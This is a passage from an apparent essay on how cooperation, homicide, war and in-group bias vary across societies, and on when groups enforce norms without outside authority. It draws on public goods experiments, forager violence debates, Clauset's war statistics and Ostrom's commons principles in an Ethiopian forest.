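| Historical prevalence of infectious disease | −0.59 | 33% | 114 |
| Quality of institutions | 0.55 | 29% | 123 |
| Intensity of kinship ties | −0.53 | 27% | 123 |
| Exposure to the Western church | 0.52 | 27% | 120 |
| Exposure to the Eastern church | 0.21 | 4% | 120 |

The top four shares add up to 116 percent, which would be impossible if the factors were independent. Countries with good institutions also tend to have looser kinship ties and less infectious disease, so the figures do not establish which factor matters most or whether any of them causes cooperation. Andre and colleagues say they do not try to establish either. Wealth overlaps with the same factors and accounts for 38 percent of the variation by itself. The theory about cousin marriage predicts the weaker link for the Eastern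 church, but Taiwan, near the top of the ranking, has almost no history under either church.

Hruschka and Henrich (2013) tried to separate these explanations in *Institutions, Parasites and the Persistence of In-group Preferences* by comparing government effectiveness and disease as predictors of how much people in 122 nations favour their own group. Government effectiveness still predicted favouritism after they controlled for disease, and it also did so within major world regions. Disease did not consistently predict favouritism once they controlled for government effectiveness. They measured favouritism rather than willingness to cooperate with strangers, but their result somewhat supports the institutional explanation.

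Migrants provide another test, because those living in the same country share its institutions even when their backgrounds differ. Andre and colleagues compared migrant groups using ancestral distance, an index of genetic and linguistic differences that reflects how long ago two populations separated. The gap in cooperation between two groups was 1.5 percentage points larger for each additional standard deviation of distance between their countries of origin. People therefore seem to bring some of the difference in cooperation with them when they move. This difference need not be genetic, since parents also pass on language, religion and habits. The effect is small, and some groups had as few as five members.

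### Expectations about other people

More cooperative societies may differ from others in what people expect of one another rather than in how selfish people are. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* found that societies with more cooperation had stricter norms against failing to cooperate, but did not place a higher value on unselfishness.

Weber and colleagues tested this idea with students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey, using the four-player game with 20 tokens and the contribution table. The students also guessed the others' average contribution, so the researchers could separate what students expected from how they responded.

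| Students in | Average guess of others' contributions | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Britain | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Turkey | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Morocco | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Conditional cooperators were the largest group in all four countries, and their share did not differ significantly. This supports the idea that the basic pattern found in Zurich extends well beyond the West. But American and British students responded more strongly, giving about 0.44 tokens more for each extra token others gave, compared with about 0.29 for Moroccan and Turkish students.

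Weber and colleagues conclude that beliefs are the main reason the Americans and Britons contributed more. In their simulation, beliefs account for 37 percent of the gap and cooperative attitudes for 14 percent, which leaves about half unexplained. Their conclusion fits Morocco much better than Turkey, where students were about as optimistic as the Americans and Britons but contributed considerably less.

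Expectations may also have mattered in a second game, in which students could pay to punish one another. This option raised contributions significantly in the United States and Britain but not in Morocco or Turkey, even though students in the two pairs of countries punished free riders to a similar degree. The Americans and Britons expected more punishment for free riding than the Moroccans and Turks did, and more than they received.

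People in almost every country underestimate how willing their compatriots are to cooperate. The University of Bonn's *Most people cooperate — and underestimate others’ willingness to cooperate* (2026) describes a second paper on the climate game, by the same four researchers. On average, respondents guessed that 47 percent of their compatriots would take the $70, when 69 percent did. Their guesses were too low in 124 of the 125 countries. In Germany they guessed 48 percent, and the true figure was 86. By the rule given earlier, a person who expects 47 percent of others to cooperate must value the donation at more than $64 for cooperation to be worthwhile. For a person who knows the true worldwide rate, that threshold falls to about $44.

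Before respondents chose, the researchers also told a random group of them that most people in the world see climate change as a serious problem. This group expected more cooperation from others and cooperated more themselves. This is encouraging for voluntary norms because it suggests that accurate information can strengthen them at little expense. But the message may also have made people more concerned about the climate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of expecting more from a partner. The link between expectations and cooperation also varied widely between countries. It was very strong in Finland and much weaker in Egypt.

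### Do the differences appear outside experiments?

The best-known field test used lost wallets. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal, Tannenbaum and Zünd had assistants hand in more than 17,000 wallets at banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries, saying they had found them nearby. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the supposed owner. The staff did not know they were in an experiment, so they were not tempted to impress an interviewer.

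The share of wallets that staff reported differed greatly between countries, and Weber and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that honesty varies across societies. In nearly every country, though, staff were more likely to report a wallet with money in it than one without, the opposite of what we would expect if they acted only out of self-interest. The measure also depends on local customs, because a clerk who kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect would count as not reporting it.

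Romano, Spadaro and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Trust Across Societies During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found no consistent link between how much a society cooperates in experiments and how cooperatively its people behaved in the pandemic or how much they supported rules against the virus. They found the same in a second dataset of 112,136 people. They suggest that a pandemic may not be a public goods problem in the usual sense. For example, someone who stays at home to avoid infection protects himself as well as others, so he may do it without being cooperative.

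This finding is hard to reconcile with the higher vaccination rates that Andre and colleagues found in more cooperative countries. Both findings could be true, because vaccination depends on supply and government organization as well as individual willingness. Either way, a country's cooperation rate in an economic game is a poor basis for predicting how its people will behave in an emergency.

### Differences within countries are larger

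Most of the variation in the climate game is between people in the same country. Differences between countries make up about 7 percent of the total variance, by a rough calculation from Andre and colleagues' figures. With 69 percent of people cooperating, the total variance in choices is 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.214. National averages have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, so the variance between countries is 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.014.

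Two randomly chosen people from the same country would make different choices about 40 percent of the time, and two people from different countries about 43 percent of the time. Some of the variation within countries is noise, since the same person might choose differently on another day. Even so, nationality is a weak guide to how a particular person will behave. In Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan, about one person in twelve still took the $100.

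National averages matter more for rules that need broad participation, such as vaccination or honest tax payment, and for what people expect of strangers.

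## How much do violence and bias against outsiders vary?

Governing dangerous technology depends on how readily people hurt one another as well as on how readily they help. Societies differ much more in violence than in cooperation with strangers.

### Homicide

Homicide is the easiest kind of violence to compare across countries, because the authorities are more likely to learn of a killing than of other crimes. *Intentional Homicide* (2026), a guide by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) to the figures it collects, defines homicide as the unlawful killing of a person by someone who meant to kill or seriously injure. The definition includes terrorist killings but excludes deaths in wars between states.

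In 2015 the world had 5.9 homicide victims for every 100,000 people, and by 2024 the rate had fallen to 5.1, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. The 2024 rate was 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 11.7 in sub-Saharan Africa and 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. The two regions with the highest rates have slightly less than a quarter of the world's people but almost two thirds of its homicide victims.

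Individual countries differ even more. UNODC's figures for 2024 include 0.2 homicides per 100,000 people in Japan, 39.7 in South Africa and 64 in Haiti. South Africa's rate was more than 170 times Japan's. Some national figures are poor, especially in Africa. If a country has reported only one year since 2000, UNODC uses that year's rate for every other year in its regional estimates. But Japan and South Africa both have figures for 2024, and no plausible counting error explains a gap that large.

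Countries where people cooperate less with strangers do not always have higher homicide rates. Egyptians cooperated least in the climate game, yet Egypt's latest homicide rate, 1.3 per 100,000 people in 2017, is less than a quarter of the American rate of 5.8 in 2023.

A society's homicide rate can also change faster than people's characters probably do. El Salvador's fell from 35.8 in 2019 to 18.1 in 2021, 7.8 in 2022 and 1.9 in 2024 (Galdamez 2025, *2024 Latin America Homicide Rate*). UNODC's figure for 2024 is higher, at 3.3, but still less than a tenth of the 2019 rate. The government credits its state of exception, emergency powers it has used since March 2022 to jail large numbers of suspected gang members. Critics object that the official count leaves out gang members and people who died in clashes with the authorities. El Salvador Info calculates that adding 38 such deaths would raise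 the 2023 rate only from 2.4 to 3.0.

The decline therefore remains even after allowing for the critics' objection, but the government's explanation is incomplete, because about half of the decline came before the state of exception began. Whatever the mix of causes, most of the people who lived in El Salvador in 2019 still lived there in 2024, many of them in prison, and their circumstances had changed much more than their dispositions could have.

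### War in small-scale societies

If violence depends so heavily on circumstances, it would help to know how people behaved before there were states, police or prisons. Researchers have argued about this for decades.

In *War before Civilization* (1996), Keeley argued that anthropologists had badly underestimated early war because they looked at staged battles with few casualties and overlooked the raids and massacres that caused most of the deaths. The psychologist Steven Pinker used Keeley's data in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) and estimated that violence caused around 15 percent of deaths in prehistoric small-scale societies.

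*Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (Fry and Söderberg, 2013) gives a much more peaceful picture. From a standard sample of world cultures compiled by other researchers, Fry and Söderberg took the 21 societies that lived by foraging and moved about in small bands. They listed every killing in the earliest good descriptions of each society, 148 in all. Of the 135 with clear details, 55 percent had one killer and one victim. Typical causes were jealousy over a woman, revenge on a particular killer, and quarrels over insults or stolen honey. Three of the societies had no recorded killings, and almost half had none by two or more people acting together. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the killings were homicides, a few were feuds and only a minority were war.

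Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Fry and Söderberg left out foragers who had settled villages, social classes or horses. In Fry's earlier comparison, every society of these kinds made war, while 62 percent of mobile bands did not. In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, the economist Bowles (2013) replied that settled foragers were common in the late Ice Age, before farmers took over their best sites, so leaving them out biases the estimate downwards. He added that all 21 societies were at least formally under the authority of a state when anthropologists described them, and that states had spent heavily on suppressing raids.

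A single society can also change the result. The Tiwi of Australia account for 69 of the 148 killings, and excluding them lowers the share of killings that arose from disputes between groups from 34 percent to 15 percent. Fry and Söderberg treat the Tiwi as exceptionally violent, but in Bowles's data they are less warlike than average. Fry and Söderberg counted recorded killings, whereas Bowles estimated the share of all deaths caused by conflict between groups, which averaged 14 percent across his 23 estimates.

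The share of killings that count as war also depends on how war is defined. If three brothers ambush a man from another band because he killed their father, Fry and Söderberg would probably call it personal revenge, because they look at the motive. Bowles counts it as conflict between groups, because several members of one group cooperated to kill a member of another, and the motive doesn't matter for his theory of how altruism evolved. He compares such killings to those by urban gangs, whose motives are also often personal. In Fry and Söderberg's data, 44 percent of the killings with clear details involved more than one killer, but only 15 percent of killings crossed the boundary between one society and another, so someone could defend almost any figure in that range as the share that was war.

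Rates are also hard to interpret when groups are small. If a band of 30 people has a single killing in ten years, its annual homicide rate is 333 per 100,000, over eight times South Africa's.

In *Violence Before Agriculture*, Thomson and Halstead tried to settle the numbers by separating foragers from farmers. They concluded that Pinker's estimate of 15 percent is much too high for people who lived before agriculture. In *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence*, Pinker (2022) praised their work and replied that he had set out to compare societies with and without states, whether or not they farmed. He quoted their estimates as support for his main claim.

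| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| Small-scale farmers, from anthropologists' records | 595 |
| Early farmers, from skeletons | 277 |
| Hunter-gatherers, from anthropologists' records | 124 |
| People before agriculture, from skeletons | 103 |
| World, 20th century | 75 |
| World, 21st century so far | 8 |

Thomson and Halstead warn that both kinds of evidence are very unreliable. Only 154 of the skeletons in their data are more than 14,000 years old, and they had to guess how many violent deaths leave no mark on bone. They are also unsure whether hunter-gatherers attacked one another more often than people did in the 20th century, when better medicine saved many of the wounded.

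These estimates support both Fry and Söderberg's view that mobile foragers fought fewer wars than farmers did and Pinker's view that people today are much less likely to die by violence than people in most societies without states. But there is enormous variation around the averages, and Thomson and Halstead think that rates before agriculture may have differed between populations by orders of magnitude.

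The peaceful cases offer some hope for norms without enforcement, but they arose under unusual conditions, none of which hold for rival states with nuclear weapons. Fry and Söderberg point out that mobile foragers had little worth looting, that no leader could order others to fight, and that people who quarrelled could move apart.

A population can go to war even if most of its members are not warlike. Men in small-scale societies usually join raids by choice, and a few of them do much of the killing. *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing. Sixty percent had done so only once, while a small group had each taken part in more than ten. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, two men joined or provoked the vast majority of raids until others killed them in revenge.

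### Has war declined?

The great powers have not fought a major war directly against one another since the early 1950s, and historians call the decades since 1945 the "long peace". It is hard to tell statistically whether this means the risk has fallen, because a handful of wars cause most of the deaths. In the data of Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the statistical study of war, 2 percent of the wars account for 80 percent of the deaths.

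Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Above about 7,000 deaths, their sizes fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* to the power −1.53. The fit implies that about 30 percent of wars above that threshold are at least ten times as large as the minimum (10 to the power −0.53), and about 9 percent are at least a hundred times as large. Human height varies far less, since no adult is even ten times as tall as another. When sizes vary this much, decades of small wars are normal, and a single later war can kill more people than all of them combined.

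Large wars were less frequent after 1939, but Clauset found that the drop could be due to chance. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, one every 12.8 years. He then simulated histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changed, keeping the real starting dates of all 95 wars and drawing each war's size at random from the historical list. In 62 percent of these histories, there was a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the post-war "long peace". He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

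The absence of a war on the scale of the Second World War since 1945 is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. In Clauset's model, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War occurs once in 161 years on average, so the chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945 is e to the power −81/161, or about 60 percent. If the true risk had halved, the chance would be about 78 percent. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise the probability of the lower risk only from 50 to 56 percent.

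The same weakness limits the case against a decline. Clauset says any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. That seems too strong for wars on the scale of the Second World War, because the absence of such a war since 1945 would be only about 1.6 times as likely if the risk had fallen tenfold as it would be if the risk had not fallen. Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, call the long-peace thesis statistically invalid, but the risk may have fallen even if the data don't show it.

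The answer also depends on whether researchers divide deaths by population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found some evidence that the risk of dying in battle declined from 1947 onwards. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Dividing by population makes sense for estimating one person's chance of dying in a war, but the number and size of wars matter more for estimating the risk of a catastrophe.

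In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker replied to Taleb that the long peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast. He says his book discusses the uneven sizes of wars at length and repeatedly denies that great violence has become impossible. Besides the count of wars, he cites evidence that conquest of territory had nearly ceased, that conscription and military spending as a share of national income had fallen, and that developed countries no longer planned to fight one another. France and Germany are surely less likely to go to war now than in 1910, though a list of battle deaths could not show this.

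This is a good reply, because evidence about causes can reveal a change long before the wars themselves could. But it also has to be checked against events since Pinker wrote. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, attempting the kind of conquest that had seemed to be dying out. The UN Statistics Division reports that civilian deaths in armed conflicts reached at least 48,011 in 2024, the most since 2015, then fell to 37,163 in 2025.

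Pinker grants that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. Both could easily be true, and for catastrophic technology, the destructiveness of the worst possible war matters at least as much as the likelihood of war.

### Bias towards one's own nation

Parochialism, which means cooperating more with members of one's own group than with outsiders, is milder and more common than violence between groups. In the 42-nation experiment described earlier, Romano and colleagues had each participant make 12 decisions, each with a different partner. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner from one of 16 nations, or someone whose nationality the participant did not know. Participants thought the researchers would publish half of their choices online under a pseudonym.

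People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference was small, averaging about a fifth of a standard deviation, and varied little from country to country, although overall giving varied more. By a rough calculation from the published figures, differences between nations account for only about 1 percent of the variation in parochialism, and the rest is between people in the same nation.

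Romano and colleagues found that good institutions, religion and a history of disease did not predict which nations were more parochial, but Hruschka and Henrich found that people favour their own group less where government is effective. Romano and colleagues suggest that such disagreements may come from differences in participants or in the task. For example, dividing money between an insider and an outsider forces people to choose between them, which Romano and colleagues' game did not.

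Participants expected compatriots to give more, which partly explains why they favoured them. They did not favour compatriots more when their choices would be public, so concern for reputation is probably not the main reason. Romano and colleagues also found that people were favouring insiders rather than punishing outsiders. This is only partly reassuring, because participants had no way to hurt anyone in the game and their foreign partners were not enemies.

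### Cooperation between Kenyan clans

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied groups that do fight. They interviewed 759 people from nine clans in four ethnic groups of northern Kenya: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. All four herd livestock in dry country, where they compete for pasture and water. Sometimes they agree to share, and sometimes they steal one another's cattle or launch large armed raids.

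The researchers asked people about 49 norms. For each pair of groups, they calculated an index of how much of the variation in answers lay between the groups rather than within them. If 30 percent of one group and 70 percent of another accept a norm, for example, the index is 0.16. The index averaged at most 0.06 between clans of the same ethnic group, and between 0.09 and 0.22 between ethnic groups. The participants also judged 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm someone from a particular group. When the index rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted probability that a participant favoured cooperation fell by nearly half.

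Handley and Mathew see this as support for cultural group selection, the theory that groups whose norms make members help one another tend to outcompete other groups, and their norms spread. Norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, which fits a history of competition. But cultural difference and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93, so their effects are hard to separate. The answers were also opinions about stories, and people may act differently when their own cattle are at risk.

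One exception is that the Rendille were more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with another Rendille clan, although they had less in common with the Samburu. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with their stronger neighbours.

### Cooperative groups can be dangerous to each other

A cattle raid takes a lot of cooperation. Each man risks his life for animals and pasture that many others will share. If a Turkana warrior shows cowardice, his age mates beat and fine him. These norms solve a social dilemma inside the group, which makes the group more dangerous to its neighbours.

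The same can happen with modern technology. Building a nuclear weapon takes thousands of people who share their work, keep secrets and trust their colleagues, so a country whose citizens cooperate well may be better at it. High rates of cooperation among compatriots are therefore little comfort when rival states have the technology, even without an arms race. A scientist who would never cheat a colleague may think that holding back research betrays his country. If he is loyal both to a professional norm of protecting humanity and to a national norm of staying ahead of an enemy, becoming more loyal will not help him decide which to follow.

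A norm of restraint between rivals must cover people on both sides, and each side must believe the other accepts it. The small bias that Romano and colleagues measured suggests that most people can do this, at least with foreigners they have no reason to fear. The Rendille show that dependence can support cooperation even where culture differs. But they had a strong reason to keep the peace because they were the weaker side, and two rivals who each expect to win may see no such reason.

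## When do groups uphold norms without outside enforcement?

People sometimes hold one another to a norm even when no court or police force backs it. In the public goods game, contributions usually fall from round to round, but the decline stops once players can fine one another. Fehr and Gächter found that players paid to punish free riders even when they couldn't gain any money by doing so. The further a player's contribution fell below those of the rest of the group, the more the others punished him.

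Fines don't have to be large to make holding back unprofitable. In the four-player game, a player who holds back one token ends up 0.6 tokens better off, and each token another player spends on punishing him takes three tokens from him. Holding back therefore stops being profitable once each withheld token leads the others to spend an extra 0.2 tokens on punishment. Students in Boston punished well above this level in the 16-city experiment by Herrmann and colleagues. On average, they each spent 2.74 tokens on punishing a player who gave at least 11 tokens less than they did. Someone who fell that far below all three of the others would lose about 25 tokens (3 × 2.74 × 3), while keeping his whole endowment could gain him at most 12.

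### One experiment in 16 cities

Most earlier experiments with punishment took place in the United States and Western Europe, where the option to punish had always raised contributions. Herrmann and colleagues tested whether it would do so elsewhere. The participants were students of similar age and social background who usually did not know one another. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in fixed groups. In the rounds with punishment, each player could assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others. Players did not learn who had punished them. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

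| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
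| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

When punishment was allowed, students gave from 29 percent of their tokens in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

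How much students gave without punishment poorly predicted how much they gave with it. Melbourne's students gave the least when they could not punish, yet they gave 14.1 tokens when they could. Students in Muscat and Dnipropetrovsk gave more than Boston's without punishment, but with it they gave little more than half as much as Boston's. A country's cooperation rate in a game without penalties, like the climate game described earlier, may therefore be a poor predictor of how well its people would uphold a norm they had to police themselves.

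### Punishing people who cooperate

Students in all 16 cities punished free riders to a similar degree. They differed much more in antisocial punishment, which means paying to punish someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Students in Boston rarely did this, but in some cities students punished such people as harshly as they punished free riders. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

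The most likely motive is revenge. Students who were fined could not see who had fined them, but they could guess it was a high contributor, since high contributors were the most likely to punish free riding. Students who received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues suggest several other motives. Someone who wants to finish ahead of the others, like the competitors described earlier, can punish anybody to get ahead, because a punishment point costs him less than it costs his target. Other students may have resented people whose generosity made them look bad. A few may have wanted to push a fairly generous player to give more.

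Antisocial punishment, which targets people who contribute, weakens the incentive to contribute. If each deduction point removes three tokens, and a player expects five points for giving nothing and none for giving everything, then giving everything costs 12 tokens but avoids a loss of 15. Even a selfish player does better by contributing. If full contributors also expect three points, contributing avoids a loss of only six tokens, so the selfish player keeps his money and the group gets less cooperation despite punishing more.

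The students' reactions fit this explanation. Below-average contributors usually gave more in the round after they were punished, but the increase was statistically significant in only 11 cities. The increase was smaller in cities where antisocial punishment was more common.

Herrmann and colleagues compared how students punished one another with two national measures. One was a survey asking people how justifiable they considered tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The other was an index of the rule of law, which covers the courts, the police, the enforcement of contracts and the likelihood of crime. Students punished free riders more and cooperators less in countries whose citizens condemned cheating more strongly. Where the rule of law was stronger, students also punished cooperators less, but their punishment of free riders did not differ significantly.

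Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment complements formal law rather than replacing it. If they are right, people may police norms worst where they have no effective courts or police. This is a problem for anyone who hopes norms will restrain rival states, which have no common police force. But the 16 cities are in only 15 countries, and antisocial punishment was also related to other national characteristics, such as individualism. In societies where people deal mostly with close family and friends, students may have seen the strangers in the laboratory as outsiders, and they might police a norm well among neighbours or colleagues.

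### Punishment outside the laboratory

It is less clear how often people punish one another like this in ordinary life. *Cross-societal variation in norm enforcement systems* (Molho, De Petrillo et al., 2024) reviewed 28 studies that compared punishment across societies. Experimenters have found some people willing to punish unfairness in every population tested, but anthropologists have described several societies in which bystanders rarely or never punish anyone. Punishment also does less good where the offender can retaliate, because it can set off a cycle of revenge.

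People seem to prefer punishment by a group. In one of the studies that Molho and colleagues reviewed, students in each of eight countries rated it more appropriate for a group to punish a norm violation than for an individual to do so. A lone punisher may seem aggressive or self-interested, while people who act for the group are more likely to seem concerned with its welfare.

Gossip is another way to enforce a norm. Knowable Magazine's *The secrets of cooperation* describes an online experiment led by the psychologist Paul Van Lange, in which participants played four rounds of a public goods game with different partners each time. Between rounds, some participants could pay to fine free riders from their last group, and others could warn a free rider's next group. The warnings raised cooperation, but the fines did not. A gossiper doesn't have to confront anyone, which probably makes retaliation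 less likely. However, gossip only works if somebody notices the breach, so it doesn't work against a company or government that breaks a promise in secret.

Gossip may also enforce norms less effectively between countries. The behavioral scientist Erez Yoeli told Knowable Magazine that norms depend on disapproval from one's own social group, and nations are the largest groups that most people strongly identify with. A scientist who loses the respect of foreign colleagues may therefore still be admired at home.

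### Ostrom's principles in an Ethiopian forest

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a government forces them to stop. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent years comparing fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight "design principles" that the lasting systems tended to share. These principles are usually absent where a commons has failed, according to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom and colleagues, 1999) argued that there are more solutions than Hardin proposed, and that government and private ownership sometimes fail too.

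A forest in the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia shows how most of the principles work in practice. Cattle were eating the young trees, and the forest was shrinking by 3 percent a year. In 2000 the state government of Oromia, with German support, began dividing the forest into blocks and giving each block to a group of local users. Rustagi describes the program in *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital in Commons Management*.

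Ostrom's first principle is that everyone should know where the resource ends and who may use it. In the Bale Mountains, neighbouring groups negotiated the boundaries of their blocks, and each group has to exclude outsiders. The second principle is that rules should suit local conditions and that users who benefit should contribute. Members may graze cattle and cut timber, and in return they must maintain the tree cover. Just under half of the groups also ban grazing for two to five months a year, which helps young trees survive.

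Other principles concern authority. The people affected by the rules should be able to change them, and governments should respect their right to organize. The Oromia government gave each group formal property rights over its block but left the group to deal with members who overuse the forest. Ostrom also recommends several layers of organization for a resource that is part of a larger system. In Oromia, the local forest administration counts each group's young trees, and groups with fewer pay a higher rent. The whole group pays this penalty, so a member who lets his cattle eat the young trees still gains at his neighbours' expense unless they stop him.

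The remaining principles concern rule-breaking. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists monitors who are users themselves or answer to them, penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, and quick, inexpensive ways to settle disputes. Mild penalties make sense for a first offence, because someone may have misunderstood a rule or had a desperate year. Even a small fine shows other users that somebody is watching, and people who persist can still face harsher penalties.

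Lasting commons have enforcement even when the state leaves them alone. Their users patrol the resource, and people who break the rules face penalties. Cooperation in these places is voluntary only in the sense that the users made the rules themselves. Ostrom's cases therefore offer little support for relying on promises that nobody checks or can enforce.

### Who does the patrolling?

Patrolling a forest takes time, and everyone in the group benefits whether or not they help. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi and colleagues (2010) studied what kind of people were willing to do it. They used an experiment to measure conditional cooperation in 49 of the Ethiopian groups and a survey to measure how much time members spent monitoring. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and an important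 reason was that conditional cooperators did more monitoring. This is some of the best evidence that people's choices in a public goods game can predict something important outside it.

A later analysis by Rustagi found that groups had the most young trees when they had both written rules limiting grazing and many conditional cooperators. Rustagi measured conditional cooperation by how closely each member's contributions in a two-player game followed his partner's. Groups averaged 67 young trees per hectare, with a range from 13 to over 165. An increase of one standard deviation in the combination of rules and conditional cooperation was associated with about 24 more young trees per hectare. Conditional cooperators made no clear difference without grazing rules, and groups with rules but few conditional cooperators sometimes did worse than groups with neither.

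Rustagi argues that rules make clear what willing people should enforce, and that their enforcement makes the rules credible. Conditional cooperators in groups with grazing rules spent twice as much time monitoring as those in groups without them. They also thought that anyone who damaged the forest was almost certain to be punished. This made them more optimistic about what others would contribute, and therefore more willing to contribute themselves.

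Nobody assigned the rules or the people to groups at random, so something else could explain the difference. Rustagi tested this by comparing types of tree. Cattle eat young broadleaf trees but avoid conifers. If the successful groups had better soil or more capable leaders, their conifers should probably have done better too. The combination of rules and conditional cooperators had a large effect on broadleaf trees and almost none on conifers. The effect was largest for *Hagenia abyssinica*, a species that cattle particularly like. This makes it much more likely that control of grazing explains the difference, though it cannot prove that conditional cooperators kept grazing under control.

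### Do people choose to live under penalties?

The Ethiopian groups adopted their own grazing rules. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, tested in the laboratory whether people would choose penalties when they could easily avoid them. Before each of 30 rounds, players chose between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group without these sanctions. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than 90 percent were in that group and contributing nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had fallen to almost nothing.

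Most players at first preferred the group without penalties and moved to the group with penalties after seeing that it earned more. They did not need to understand in advance why penalties would help them. Many who had been free riding began to contribute once they moved.

Discussion can also help groups uphold norms. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) had laboratory groups draw on a shared resource. Groups that could talk and then chose their own system of fines earned close to the maximum. When the experimenters let players fine one another but not talk, the fines were heavy enough to use up the gains from cooperation.

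These experiments support a system in which willing parties first agree on penalties among themselves and others join when they see that it works. But in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, free riders could not harm the players who left their group. A country or company that stays outside an agreement on a dangerous technology can still cause a disaster for everyone inside it. The experiment also took 30 rounds to reach near-unanimity, and players could learn from early losses because a bad round cost them only a little money.

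### When fines backfire

Penalties can also make people less cooperative. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. Several centres introduced a small fine for lateness. The number of late parents rose, eventually to about twice the earlier level, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

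Economists call this crowding out, because an outside incentive displaces a person's own reasons to cooperate. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now treat the extra time as a service they were paying for. But parents may also not have known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that it would cost them very little. If so, they came late because the penalty was small, and a large fine would have worked. Either way, a small fine for a serious breach may be worse than none, especially if a company can list it as an ordinary business expense.

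Rewards can have a similar problem. Yoeli and colleagues reviewed earlier research on ways to encourage people to help others, and found that money worked only sometimes, while making people's good deeds public consistently helped. Yoeli told Knowable Magazine that payment "muddies the water", since observers can no longer tell whether someone acted out of generosity. Large enough payments do work, but the amount needed can be very high. A survey of 782 people in Germany found that a significant increase in COVID-19 vaccination would have required payments of at least 3,250 euros each.

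The Ethiopian forest case shows how penalties can instead support people's willingness to cooperate. When others face a penalty for not cooperating, a conditional cooperator can be confident that he will not be the only one making a sacrifice. This probably works best when he sees the penalty as fair and the people who impose it as part of his own group.

Moral appeals without penalties can backfire as well. The behavioral scientists Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao ran an experiment in which one person divided money with a stranger. Participants were more likely to share equally when told that others had done so, but not when told that others thought everyone should. Bicchieri suggests that hearing what people should do can suggest that they don't do it. A code of conduct for scientists may have the same weakness if it describes proper behavior without giving evidence that other laboratories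 comply.

### From forests to dangerous technology

*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) is relevant to whether rivals who share a dangerous technology could govern themselves as the Ethiopian herders do. Stern examined how well Ostrom's principles apply to global resources, such as the climate, and to the risks of emerging technologies, and concluded that most of the principles apply with some changes.

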